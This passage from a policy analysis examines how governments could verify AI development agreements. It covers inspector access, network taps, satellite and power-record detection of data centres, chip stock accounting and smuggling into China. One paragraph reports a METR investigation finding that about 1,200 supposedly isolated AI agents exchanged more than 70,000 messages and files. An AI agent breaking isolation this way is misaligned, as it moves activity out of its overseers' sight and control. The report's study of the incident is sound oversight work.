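Hendrycks and Khoja say many American security analysts already understand the stakes and that we should assume their Chinese counterparts are just as alert. They also expect leaders' attitudes to change, as they did about nuclear weapons, noting that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. This is a fair reason to think governments will worry about a rival's AI, but it does not explain how they would know that the threshold was near. Delaney expects China's awareness to grow considerably as AI affects the world more, though he thinks its establishment may still struggle to take speculation about decisive power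 seriously.

One defender of MAIM, commenting on Wildeford and Delaney's article, conceded that limited visibility makes MAIM less stable than nuclear deterrence. The commenter saw no great problem while laboratories have terrible security and there are few frontier data centres. But the commenter expected that states would eventually have to work at keeping their projects visible, for example by agreeing to disclose how much computing power they have, where it is and what they are using it for.

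## The view that rivals must grant each other access

A third group would begin with disclosure. Its members agree with MAIM's defenders that a state can find a rival's large data centres on its own, and with the critics that it will struggle to learn what the machines inside are doing. They think the state needs the rival's permission to learn that.

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten ways of checking an agreement by how much permission each requires. National technical means require none, but other methods work only if a government lets inspectors in or the parties have agreed on rules for the chips. FAS's *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* likewise treats satellite images as one of several methods for monitoring future agreements.

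### What access adds

Suppose Norvia and Meridia agree that neither will carry out a training run above 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty. Each first declares its data centres and what they do. Meridia could easily lie, but its list still makes Norvia's satellites more useful. Without the list, Norvia might find a hot building full of chips and not know whether it broke the agreement. Once the list exists, any large data centre missing from it is a violation, so Norvia can object without first working out what the building is for.

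Inspectors then visit the declared sites, count the chips and install measuring devices. A power meter gives a rough total of the arithmetic the chips have done, which should match the work Meridia says they did. But a forbidden run would need only 0.3 per cent of what the 100,000 chips in the countryside could deliver in 100 days. An estimate based on power use is unlikely to be that precise, so the meter might expose a huge secret run but would probably miss one just over the limit.

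Network taps, which copy the data passing between chips, allow a finer check. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes how this could work. The recorded data are secured against changes before the verifier picks some records at random to examine. The verifier then reruns the declared program on the recorded inputs, using computers cut off from any outside network. If the results differ from those on record, either the declaration was false or something went wrong with the rerun.

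The sample can be small. If one record in 1,000 is false and the verifier checks 5,000, the chance of catching at least one false record is

1 − 0.999^5000 ≈ 99.3 per cent,

however many million records there are. This assumes that the taps miss nothing and that an honest rerun always gives the same answer. Neither is guaranteed. AI programs can produce slightly different results on the same inputs, and a cheat could write code designed to pass a partial rerun.

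The devices also have to work continuously, because all 100,000 chips together could finish a run of 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours. The forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo worried about monthly audits in *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours podcast interview recorded in July 2026, because the laboratory could do as it liked between visits.

### Three designs

*Verifying International Agreements on AI*, by Mauricio Baker of RAND and colleagues, surveys methods that governments could use to check compliance with many different rules. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Baker and his colleagues propose six layers of checking: security features built into the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Each layer, once fully developed, should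 be able to verify compliance by itself, so a cheat would have to defeat all six. The researchers want the checks to be confidential, so that the verifier never obtains the model or its code.

MIRI's treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, is meant to stop progress towards superintelligence, perhaps for decades. It would require approval and monitoring for training runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP, and ban larger ones. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility. At the 40 per cent efficiency assumed for Meridia, 16 such chips would take about five years to reach the upper limit. Inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips in monitored facilities, while engineers developed tamper-resistant chips that could report their own use. The treaty would also ban research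 that leads towards superintelligence, because better algorithms could make the computing limits useless.

The AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo leads, wants to slow AI development rather than stop it. In July 2026 it published its proposal as a scenario running to 2040. In its announcement, *AI 2040 Plan A*, the group describes the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under the plan, the United States and China would publicly declare their computing power, and the world would pause new training runs. Scott Alexander, who helped write the plan, says in *Introducing Plan A* that the two countries would then move nearly all their chips to licensed data centres that the other side's auditors could inspect.

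When training resumed, companies would have to publish their research methods and a running log of their research data centres' activity, though not the model weights. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that a few government auditors might mistake dangerous work for harmless safety research, because only an expert would recognise it. If the logs were public, rival companies and foreign governments could inspect them too. Besides checking chip use, a rival could follow how the models were built and study the algorithms behind them. According to the programme's summary, the extra cost would be 0.1 to 1 per cent of the cost of each new data centre.

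### The search for undeclared sites

A network tap in one building cannot detect a second, undeclared one. All three designs therefore still need intelligence work, most of all to search for undeclared buildings.

Baker and colleagues think national intelligence can contribute to every part of verification, including the search for hidden data centres. In that search, it would work alongside inspections, satellite images and records of each chip's owners. An agency may be able to gather this intelligence without the other side's consent, but third parties would struggle to confirm its reports. A government with a good source inside Meridia might be certain of a violation and still be unable to persuade its allies without exposing the source.

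MIRI proposes that the member countries' intelligence and police agencies work together to locate chips. They would combine sales records, power monitoring and informants with challenge inspections, which are visits to a suspicious site at another party's request. MIRI would also let the United States and China check each other independently, because neither is likely to trust an international body to do all the checking.

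The AI Futures Project expects to trace nearly all existing chips (98.5 per cent, in Alexander's account) and argues that the rest would be too few for a covert project to overtake the open ones quickly. But *Additional research for Plan A* reports that many of the group's members had different intuitions about covert projects and that the group remains substantially uncertain.

Consent also helps little if a government does not know what it owns. In Kokotajlo's example, China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to say where thousands of smuggled chips had gone, and Washington would assume that they were in a secret project. He thinks it matters more for a deal that China knows where its chips are than that the United States does. Poorly enforced export controls could therefore make later verification harder by encouraging smuggling that neither government can see.

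### Objections to letting rivals in

Arnold's worry that anyone who can monitor a laboratory can steal from it also applies to invited inspectors. *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) lists this tradeoff between transparency and security among the main challenges, along with proving a negative, such as that no secret project exists.

Leaks are a greater danger for algorithms than for weights. Suppose the computers that rerun Meridia's work could leak no more than 1,000 bits per second. Leaking the two terabytes of weights in a trillion-weight model would take about 500 years, but leaking a one-page description of a new training method would take less than half a minute. Confidential checking could therefore probably protect the weights, but Meridia would have good reason to worry about its algorithms.

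Plan A avoids this problem by requiring companies to publish the ideas. Friedman points out in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that this creates a political difficulty. China would be attracted to the deal by access to American algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington would be least willing to make. If the deal instead preserved a decisive American lead, Beijing would see it as containment, and better measuring devices would not settle that dispute.

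Some of the devices do not exist yet. Baker and colleagues expect that cheats could evade both the chip features and the external devices until researchers make substantial progress. Whistleblower programmes and interviews need much less preparation, but their value depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal or practised at lying those people are. Cankaya's *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* lists basic engineering questions that remain open, such as whether an optical signal needs amplifying after a tap splits it. Cankaya wants a pilot to show that existing data centres can be fitted with equipment that restricts them to running AI models.

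Alexander thinks the monitoring technology could be ready in one to two years. He has recommended grants to groups building it, so he knows the field but may also be inclined to optimism. The think tank IFP has proposed that the American government and industry build test facilities and one fully verifiable data centre. A crisis could easily come before any of this is finished. The AI Futures Project accepts in *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* that its plan would be riskier and more frantic if the tools came late.

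Even with perfect access, the parties would still have to agree on what they had seen. One critic, in *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, expects the experts to disagree and finds no procedure in Plan A for settling such disputes, other than the two presidents bargaining and threatening each other. Kokotajlo replied that openness would still be a significant improvement on the present. That seems right for observation, since governments with the same logs would have less to guess about.

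### What the test-ban talks settled

No inspection scheme removes all doubt, so governments have to decide how much doubt to accept. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union faced this question when they began negotiating a ban on nuclear tests in Geneva in 1958. Scientists from both blocs had proposed a network of some 170 monitoring posts on land. But new data from American underground tests suggested that seismologists would confuse more explosions with earthquakes than the scientists had thought, and the negotiators began to argue over how many suspicious tremors a year foreign inspectors could investigate on site.

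The Americans at one stage wanted 20 inspections a year and eventually came down to seven. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, regarded inspections as a cover for spying and never offered more than three. Seismologists could estimate how many earthquakes would look like explosions, but not what chance of getting caught would deter Moscow or how many inspectors it could tolerate, so both sides' figures were political judgments.

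In 1963 the negotiators gave up on banning underground tests, which continued for decades, and banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Each side could monitor those with its own instruments, so the treaty included no inspections. President Kennedy told Americans that any treaty carried some risk, but far less than unrestricted testing.

An equivalent AI agreement would limit only what rivals can already see, such as very large data centres, and would not cover algorithms. Governments might be able to agree on that sooner than on Plan A's open laboratories. But an undetected nuclear test would have given the Soviet Union only a modest advantage. Leaders who believe that one hidden AI project could be decisive will tolerate much less doubt about compliance than Kennedy did.

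### Washington, Beijing and the outside evaluators

The United States and China have agreed to talk about AI. On 25 September 2026, after Donald Trump's summit with Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", according to Axios in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. China's statement the next day called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", as the Express Tribune reported in *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*. The next exchange is due by November.

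As reported, neither arrangement lets one country look inside the other's laboratories. An incident channel carries only what the owner knows and chooses to share. In the Hugging Face break-in, the owner at first knew nothing. The two countries also have not yet agreed on a limit for inspectors to check. On 29 September Trump vowed never to "stifle" AI, according to the Associated Press. The accord he signed that day with six American technology companies provides for an outside auditor, but it is voluntary and does not involve China.

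The companies may allow some outside access before the governments do. *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development*, from the news agency ANI, reports that on 12 September Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, committed his company to letting outside evaluators work inside it, and that Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. These evaluators could test models before release and might see how much of the research was being done by AI.

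Beijing can read whatever the evaluators publish. In August the research organisation METR published its investigation of the Hugging Face attack, reporting that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. A foreign intelligence service would have needed a very good source to learn that. But a report that found no problems would reassure Beijing much less, because Beijing did not choose the evaluators and could suspect them of leaving things out. The evaluators would also not see a secret government project or another company's work. Washington gains even less from the pledges, since both companies are American and it wants to know about Chinese laboratories.

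## Whether a large AI data centre can be hidden

Private researchers now fairly routinely use commercial satellite images to find ordinary data centres that draw more than about 10 megawatts. It is much less certain how well they, or an intelligence service, could find one that its owner was trying to hide, because nearly all the public evidence comes from sites whose owners made no such attempt.

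### What analysts look for

AI chips use an unusual amount of power for their size. According to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a modern rack of 72 Nvidia chips draws over 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a common rack in other data centres. The cooling equipment is usually so large that it has to stand outside, on the roof or along the walls.

Analysts look for this cooling equipment first. Cooling towers have a few very large round fans, while air-cooled chillers are long boxes with many small ones. Epoch AI's *Methodology* adds two other features: rows of backup diesel generators and a substation that connects the site to the grid. A warehouse may have the same large footprint and flat, pale roof, but it is unlikely to have all three. A building with only trucks and loading bays around its edges is probably a warehouse.

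These features do not look the same everywhere. American substations are mostly open grey lots full of steel frames and cables, but those in China and the United Arab Emirates are often indoors. Some chillers are indoors too, and a substation beside a data centre may supply a different customer. For this reason, a trained imagery analyst treats such patterns as guidelines in a study published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS).

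The best time to observe a data centre is during construction. Before the roof goes on, a satellite can photograph the floor of the hall, and an analyst may be able to work out how many rows of racks it will hold. Once the building is finished, its exterior changes little, and cars in the car park show only that people are probably at work.

Infrared images can help show whether a data centre is running. SatVu, which sells them, claims in *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* that its satellites can tell when a site starts running, often days or weeks before the owner announces it. It says its images, at a resolution of 3.5 metres, can also show that only one building on a supposedly finished campus is drawing power. These are a vendor's claims about its own product, and they concern sites that the customer already knows about. The FAS study leaves thermal images to future research,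 though it expects that useful heat signatures would be visible at that resolution.

### From cooling fans to chips

Epoch's analysts usually have some idea of where to look for a data centre. They follow news reports, company announcements and social media posts, and sometimes find one data centre while looking for another. When the New York Times reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi, the analysts knew only roughly where the sites were. They searched satellite images of Madison County until they found a large area of freshly cleared land, and recognised the design of the buildings there from an Amazon site in Indiana.

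Once they have the location, they estimate the site's size from its cooling equipment. They identify the type of unit, count the units and fans, and measure the fans and the space each unit takes up. From the specifications of several hundred commercial products, they have worked out how much heat a unit with those dimensions can remove. The calculation is then

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead.

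IT power is the power available to the computers. The overhead accounts for the heat that the cooling system removes from power supplies and lighting. Unless they have better information, the analysts estimate the whole facility's power by multiplying IT power by 1.2 for the largest cloud companies and 1.4 for other owners.

One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model estimated their cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. The analysts could check this against a permit, which listed a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. That converts to about 212 megawatts, so the estimate was within about 1%.

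Last, the analysts estimate the number of chips from the IT power. They infer which chips are inside from what the owner had bought by the previous quarter. They then divide the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, and convert the total into H100-equivalents. For the whole Omaha site, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* gives 237 megawatts of IT power and 199,000 H100-equivalents, or about 1.2 kilowatts per H100-equivalent.

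### How far wrong the estimates can be

Epoch AI believes that 80 per cent of its estimates of IT power are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so an estimate of 100 megawatts would usually mean between about 70 and 140. The errors get much bigger if analysts misidentify the equipment. At Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, they mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers, and the model's estimate came out at 1.5 gigawatts. They noticed the mistake because that figure was absurd for a building of that size, but they might have missed a similar mistake that produced a plausible one.

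Other sources help to catch such mistakes. For OpenAI's Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, the analysts had six separate estimates of each building's total power, ranging from 139 to 190 megawatts, and settled on 147. American permits are especially useful. A data centre normally needs an air-quality permit for its diesel generators, and the application may include blueprints, the number of buildings and the owner's name. But developers often work through holding companies with uninformative names for as long as they can. Meta used one called Wildcat LLC, according to Cleanview's *How we identified 500+ planned data centers*. Many other countries publish fewer documents or none.

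The type of chip is probably a larger source of error than the cooling. The Abilene site provides 1,019,000 H100-equivalents from 824 megawatts of IT power, by Epoch AI's count, while a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia provides 81,000 from 170 megawatts. At those rates, 100 megawatts would support about 124,000 H100-equivalents at Abilene and 48,000 in Inner Mongolia. An observer who measured the power perfectly but guessed the wrong chips could therefore misjudge the site's computing capacity by a factor of more than two. FAS notes that the researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz wrote in 2024 that the number of chips, their type and their power use were all hard to extract from satellite images. Later work has largely answered their doubts about power, but their doubts about chips still seem justified.

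A Chinese project that had to use Huawei's less efficient chips would need over twice the power and cooling of an American project with the same computing capacity, so it would be easier to spot.

### Watching a site in China

The Huawei site is a good test of whether the method works in a rival country. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* gives a timeline for each building on the campus. Land clearing began in October 2023, and the first building was running by June 2025. The analysts could tell because satellite images showed coloured smears over some of its cooling fans, which appear when the blades are moving. In March 2026 they saw water vapour above that building's cooling towers but none above those of a second building, which still had a crane over it, and concluded that the second building was not yet running at full capacity. It reached full capacity by May, and another building followed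 in August, bringing the campus to 170 megawatts.

So a foreign observer could have watched this site for about 20 months before its first chips were in use. Epoch's analysts could also use the images to distinguish between kinds of computing. They did not count the northern of the campus's three zones because it lacks the cooling capacity that AI work would need. Satellites may therefore be better at telling AI data centres from others than Scher and Thiergart suggest, at least for modern sites that nobody is disguising.

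But nobody was hiding Horinger, where the clearing began after an official ceremony. The analysts also used company disclosures and a local government notice that one building had passed a completion step. They cannot always establish who owns the chips. Epoch AI's *VNET Bayin Ulanqab* describes another site in Inner Mongolia with 123,000 H100-equivalents, and says only that they "possibly" belong to ByteDance, the company behind TikTok.

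Some news of Chinese construction comes from people before there is much to photograph. In September 2026, TechNode (2026) relayed a Bloomberg report that DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a site it is building in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's sources, unnamed people familiar with the matter, also said the whole project aims for gigawatt-scale power consumption. An analyst can use this report to work out roughly where to look and what to expect.

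### Checking what owners say

An owner may also exaggerate its progress. Khazna, an Emirati company, announced in October 2024 that it had broken ground on a 100-megawatt data centre in Ajman. The FAS study compared the company's announcements with satellite images. The first announcement was accurate, since images from five months earlier already showed two fenced construction yards. In April 2025 Khazna said that the steel structures were complete, but an image from earlier that month showed builders still laying the foundations, and the steelwork was only nearing completion in August. Khazna might have meant something else by "steel structures", according to the study. But it also moved the promised opening from the third quarter of 2025 to December 2026, which is consistent with the slower progress seen in the images.

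The Ajman images ease one of Arnold's worries, that states will spread false information about their progress. A state could not easily pretend to have built a large data centre, but it could still lie about what was inside, because satellite images show only the roof once the hall is finished.

The FAS study's other case is Colossus, xAI's data centre in Memphis, Tennessee. The local utility had published the location and capacity of two substations, one of 8 megawatts and one of 150. Later images showed a third, about as large as the second, so an analyst could infer another 150 megawatts. The utility later confirmed that xAI had requested that amount. Estimates based on the cooling equipment were less precise, ranging from 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published figure of 300.

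Colossus also had 35 gas turbines in April 2025, when its owner, xAI, had permits for only 15, as shown by photographs from a flight arranged to photograph the site. A foreign government could not have sent a plane over Memphis, but according to the study, good satellite images would probably also have been enough to count the turbines.

### What the public search has missed

Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 15 per cent for Epoch's coverage is out of date. It comes from Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), when the database covered only 13 large sites, all in the United States. Those sites held 2.5 million H100-equivalents, out of roughly 15 million that manufacturers had delivered worldwide. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* records that by September 2026 the database covered 86 sites and an estimated 44 per cent of global AI computing capacity. It has since grown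 to 96 sites and an estimated 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent.

Most of this increase probably came from searching in more places, since Epoch's analysts had hardly looked outside the United States for the first version. The percentage is therefore a poor measure of how many data centres can be found. The missing half includes sites the analysts have not yet looked for, sites that opened before 2024, which they mostly exclude, and smaller sites that nobody had mentioned in public. They think sites below 100 megawatts could add up to a significant amount. An intelligence service with its own satellites and many more analysts would presumably find a larger share.

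Some data centres are hard to spot even though nobody has tried to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own AI chips. Epoch expects this kind of design to become less practical as chips use more power in less space. Small data centres may share a building with offices or shops. According to the FAS study, analysts probably could not reliably find even very large data centres without some idea of where to look, because the buildings can be too generic. The study also found that automatic searches of satellite images are still mostly an idea.

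### How small a site can be and still stand out

In at least one attempt to automate detection, Joshua Clymer built a program in 2025 that judges whether a building is a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten report that it found every site in its sample with a power capacity above 10 megawatts. It missed all four sites below 10 megawatts, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to support a firm conclusion. A classifier that found half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about one time in 16. Clymer had no example between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the size below which detection fails could lie anywhere in that range. His perfect score on the larger sites also calls for caution. If there had been 20 of them, for instance, a classifier that misses one large site in ten would have had about a 12 per cent chance of finding them all. Koopmanschap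 and Barten do not say how often the classifier mistook other buildings for data centres, which would determine how much work it left for human analysts.

Their own analysis gives a physical reason to expect a change in how easily a data centre can be detected at around 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100-equivalents. A data centre of that size fits into about 2,000 square metres but needs cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, 43 per cent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones. A row of tall towers beside such a small building is therefore unusual enough to notice.

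A data centre with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use air-cooled chillers instead, like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. One with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container and uses the kind of air-conditioning unit that 43 per cent of American commercial buildings have.

| H100-equivalents | Power | If the owner does not hide the site | If the owner hides it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Satellites should find it | Difficult to hide, but observers could still miss it |
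| 10,000 | 10 MW | Observers should usually find it | Observers could miss it |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Hard to tell from a hospital or hotel | Harder still |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No distinctive outward sign | No distinctive outward sign |

Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their threshold of 10,000 chips rests on a single study, Clymer's. A more determined search might find smaller sites, and intelligence agencies may have abilities they keep secret. Scher and Thiergart are more cautious and think a search for data centres may be effective above 50,000 chips, but they would rather not depend on it even then.

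An observer would also have many sites to check. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, which probably leaves out many company-owned and Chinese ones.

### What electricity records add

Electricity use can also reveal a data centre. An office or shop uses much more power by day than at night, but a data centre runs around the clock, so its load is high and nearly flat. The load still varies somewhat, because idle time and maintenance keep the average AI data centre at only 60 to 80 per cent of its capacity, according to Epoch AI. Even so, a utility could quickly pick out most large sites from its customers' records.

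A search for constant electricity use would also pick out many other customers. Aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories run continuously because stopping and restarting is expensive. Cryptocurrency mines resemble AI data centres even more closely, since they are buildings full of specialised computers that earn money every hour they are on. Koopmanschap and Barten note that American officials have identified 137 of these mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 megawatts. They average 75 megawatts each, enough for a substantial AI data centre. A much smaller load of 100 kilowatts does not stand out among those of millions of American businesses.

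Power records work best combined with images, because the two methods tend to fail for different reasons. A smelter draws steady power, as a data centre does, but looks nothing like one from above. A disguised data centre may look like a warehouse, but a warehouse should not use 100 megawatts. A site flagged by both methods deserves a closer look, although it might still be a cryptocurrency mine.

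The main difficulty for a foreign observer is getting the utility's records, since either the utility has to cooperate or an agency has to steal them. Scher and Thiergart include power grid analysis among the methods that a national intelligence service could use to find undeclared sites, but this analysis is easier at home than in a rival's country. A site with its own power plant may not appear in a utility's records at all, though the plant would give observers another structure to photograph.

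### When the owner does not want to be found

All these methods depend on features that an owner could try to suppress or disguise. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that observers cannot rule out hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think 100,000 would be difficult to hide, but say that nobody has studied concealment enough to know its limits. Perhaps a million chips have no traceable owner, which gives only a very rough upper bound on hidden computing capacity.

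*Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* finds the seabed a comparatively unlikely place to hide a data centre, partly because large training runs need frequent hands-on repairs. Seismic sensors can detect activity at underground sites that cameras cannot. However, they have to be placed near the site, so they can confirm a suspicion but are of little use for searching a country.

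A state might hide AI chips inside a known data centre rather than hide the building. Scher and Thiergart worry that it will be too easy to hide AI chips among other computers. There are tens of thousands of data centres in the world, and only a small fraction are likely to house AI chips. If a covert project were inside a known cloud data centre, an analyst would see the building in satellite images but have no reason to single it out. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* recommends that inspectors check declared data centres for hidden rooms, and says satellite images will probably be most useful when someone can then visit a suspicious site. Without a right to visit, an observer may be unable to confirm or rule out a suspicion, even with more images.

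A covert data centre, however, has to escape notice throughout construction, while builders and suppliers come and go, and then for as long as the training lasts. At the large American sites in Epoch's original database, builders took between one and 3.6 years from the start of construction to reach a gigawatt. A smaller site takes less time, but the first building at Horinger still took 20 months.

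### What a hidden site could train

How long that is depends on the number of chips. Take a training run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, somewhat more than Meridia's site could complete in 100 days. With 100,000 H100s, each performing 10^15 operations per second at 40 per cent utilisation, the run takes

5 × 10^26 ÷ (100,000 × 10^15 × 0.4) = 1.25 × 10^7 seconds,

or about 145 days. Estimates of the power such a site would need range from 100 to 150 megawatts, depending partly on how much of the supporting equipment they include, so 130 is a reasonable figure. That is far above the level at which ordinary data centres become conspicuous.

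The same run takes almost four years with 10,000 chips and about 13 megawatts, and 40 years with 1,000 chips. While a site small enough to be overlooked worked through the run, competitors would keep adding capacity. According to Epoch AI, the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months since August 2024. If that continued for four years, about as long as the 10,000-chip run would take, the record would grow more than a hundredfold.

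These figures somewhat understate what the owner could do. Epoch believes that most frontier training now uses 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast, and this would cut the run on 10,000 chips to two years. Newer chips also do more computing per watt. Epoch projects that in 2028 Google's Omaha site will have 904,000 H100-equivalents on 395 megawatts of IT power. At that rate, a site with 10 megawatts for its computers could hold about 23,000 H100-equivalents and finish the run in less than two years, or less than one with 8-bit numbers. The 10-megawatt limit is based on how visible the cooling is, so more computing will fit under it as chips improve.

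An owner could also link several small sites together, and observers would then do better to count chips than to look for buildings. The owner might not even need a training run of this size. A state that had stolen the weights of a finished model could run copies of it on a few thousand chips, in a building that looks like a hospital or a hotel from above.

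## Whether the chips can be counted

A small data centre may look like a hospital from above, but only a handful of factories can make its chips. A state that knew how many chips the world had produced, and where most of them had gone, could work out how many a covert project might have without finding the building. The calculation is simple, but outsiders have to estimate nearly every figure in it.

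### Where the chips come from

TSMC makes the logic chips on extreme-ultraviolet lithography machines that only ASML builds, then joins them to high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron. Koopmanschap and Barten write that no other firm can yet do this last step, called advanced packaging, at a comparable scale or yield. The finished chips go to server makers, which sell the servers to cloud companies and other buyers.

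An observer can use each step to check the others. Every chip of a given model needs a fixed amount of memory, for instance, so an observer can estimate the maximum number of chips from memory production. A new source of supply would also be hard to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten think a factory for frontier chips is too large and complex to build in secret today, and they expect this to remain true for some years.

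Under an agreement, inspectors could follow each new chip from the factory to a monitored data centre. States would then have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new ones could be diverted afterwards. Koopmanschap and Barten consider only whether this is technically feasible, not the legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. Without an agreement, a state has to rely on what companies and customs offices publish and whatever its spies can find out.

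### The stock account

The account takes the chips produced and removes those that the observer can explain:

produced − located − retired = unaccounted for.

Epoch AI estimates production mainly from what chip makers earn and what their chips cost, then divides the chips among owners. Nvidia has said that its four or five largest customers provide about half of its data-centre revenue, and financial analysts have estimated each one's share. Epoch compares these shares with the companies' total capital spending. Analysts put Meta's share at about 11 per cent in 2024. If that share had held in 2025, Nvidia chips would have taken up a shrinking part of Meta's budget during an AI boom, which seemed unlikely, so Epoch raised the share to about 13 per cent.

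Power figures can help too. CoreWeave, which rents out AI chips, told investors that it had 53,000 chips and 70 megawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, and 250,000 chips and 360 megawatts a year later. The added chips therefore needed

290 megawatts ÷ 197,000 ≈ 1,470 watts each,

including their share of the servers and network. In 2025 CoreWeave disclosed only its power capacity, so Epoch used this ratio, with higher ones for newer chips, to estimate how many it had added. The estimate implied revenue of $4.93 billion for the year, and CoreWeave actually earned $5.1 billion. Beijing can do the same sums, since American companies publish these figures for their investors.

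For the whole world, Koopmanschap and Barten take Epoch's figures and get

20.2 million produced − 15.7 million traced to a named company = 4.5 million not traced.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) counts chips in H100-equivalents. It lists about 5 million for Google, roughly a quarter of the world total. The number of physical chips is smaller because the newest chips do more than twice the work of an H100. The world total also leaves out the chips that Meta and Microsoft design for themselves. These are few, but they are Epoch AI's main known omission.

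Koopmanschap and Barten do not deduct retired chips. This matters little at present because most of the stock is new. Epoch estimates that Nvidia shipped almost three times as much computing capacity in 2025 as in 2024. It could matter more later, since an owner could claim to have scrapped chips but keep them, so observers would need to see the chips destroyed. Falsely writing off 2 per cent of the present stock would hide about 400,000 H100-equivalents, four times as many as Meridia had in the countryside.

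### What the remainder could hide

Of the 4.5 million chips, Koopmanschap and Barten attribute 1.12 million to China and 3.36 million to other owners. Epoch has not broken down China's total by company, so an American analyst would learn less from the account about China's chips, his main interest, than about the others.

The other 3.36 million mostly belong to ordinary businesses. They include dozens of smaller cloud companies, national AI projects in countries such as France and Canada, and Tesla, which told investors it had 120,000 H100-equivalents. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that an investigator could trace much of the 4.5 million, leaving about a million untraced. They treat this as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster.

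The bound is very rough. In April 2026 Epoch found that it had failed to subtract Oracle's Nvidia chips from the "Other" category, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*. The mistake inflated that category and the world total by about a million H100-equivalents, as much as all the stock that might be hidden. The account also leaves out Nvidia's own inventory, worth $21 billion at the end of 2025. It records a chip as sold when a server builder receives it, which may be months before anyone switches it on.

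Knowing which company owns the chips is not enough to establish where they are or who is using them. Epoch AI's search for data centres has located only an estimated 46 per cent of world capacity, although most of the rest probably has a known owner. Its *AI Chip Owners* credits rented chips to the cloud company that owns them, so OpenAI and Anthropic barely appear in it.

The one-million bound therefore holds only if a covert project uses no chips with a known owner. A government could instead take over some of a large company's chips. Epoch AI calculates that five American companies held 71 per cent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025. If the US government borrowed a tenth of that capacity for a secret project, China would see no change in the ownership figures.

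If a state put a million untraced H100-equivalents in one place, they would need about 1,300 megawatts at the rate used for Meridia, and satellites would almost certainly find the site. In groups of 10,000, they would fill 100 sites, each close to the smallest size at which a data centre still stands out. Counting chips therefore limits the total a state can hide, and satellite images restrict how many of those it can keep in one building. If the 100 sites worked together as well as a single one, which they probably would not, they could finish a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP in about two weeks.

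### Chips smuggled into China

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. Smugglers evade the restrictions by buying through companies elsewhere in Asia, so a chip running in China may be recorded as a sale to Singapore or Malaysia. In Koopmanschap and Barten's account, most smuggled chips are presumably among the 3.36 million with other owners.

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives the most detailed public estimate of chip smuggling into China. Its median is 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median would be about a third of China's total, and the upper end more than half.

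Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. It first used indictments and press investigations about chips leaving legitimate channels, which gave a median estimate of 530,000. It then estimated how many vendors were selling banned chips inside China and how many chips each sold, which gave 700,000. The public allegations add up to nearly 300,000 chips, and two cases account for about nine-tenths of those.

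In the larger case, American prosecutors charged three people connected to the server maker Super Micro, including a co-founder, with conspiring to send servers containing $2.5 billion worth of Nvidia chips to Chinese customers in 2024 and 2025, according to FDD (2026), an American think tank. Epoch reports that the indictment explicitly states only that $510 million worth reached China, though other passages suggest that most of the servers did. In the second case, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia counted the equivalent of about 86,000 at Megaspeed's data centres. The gap of 50,000 does not show where the missing chips went, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none reached China.

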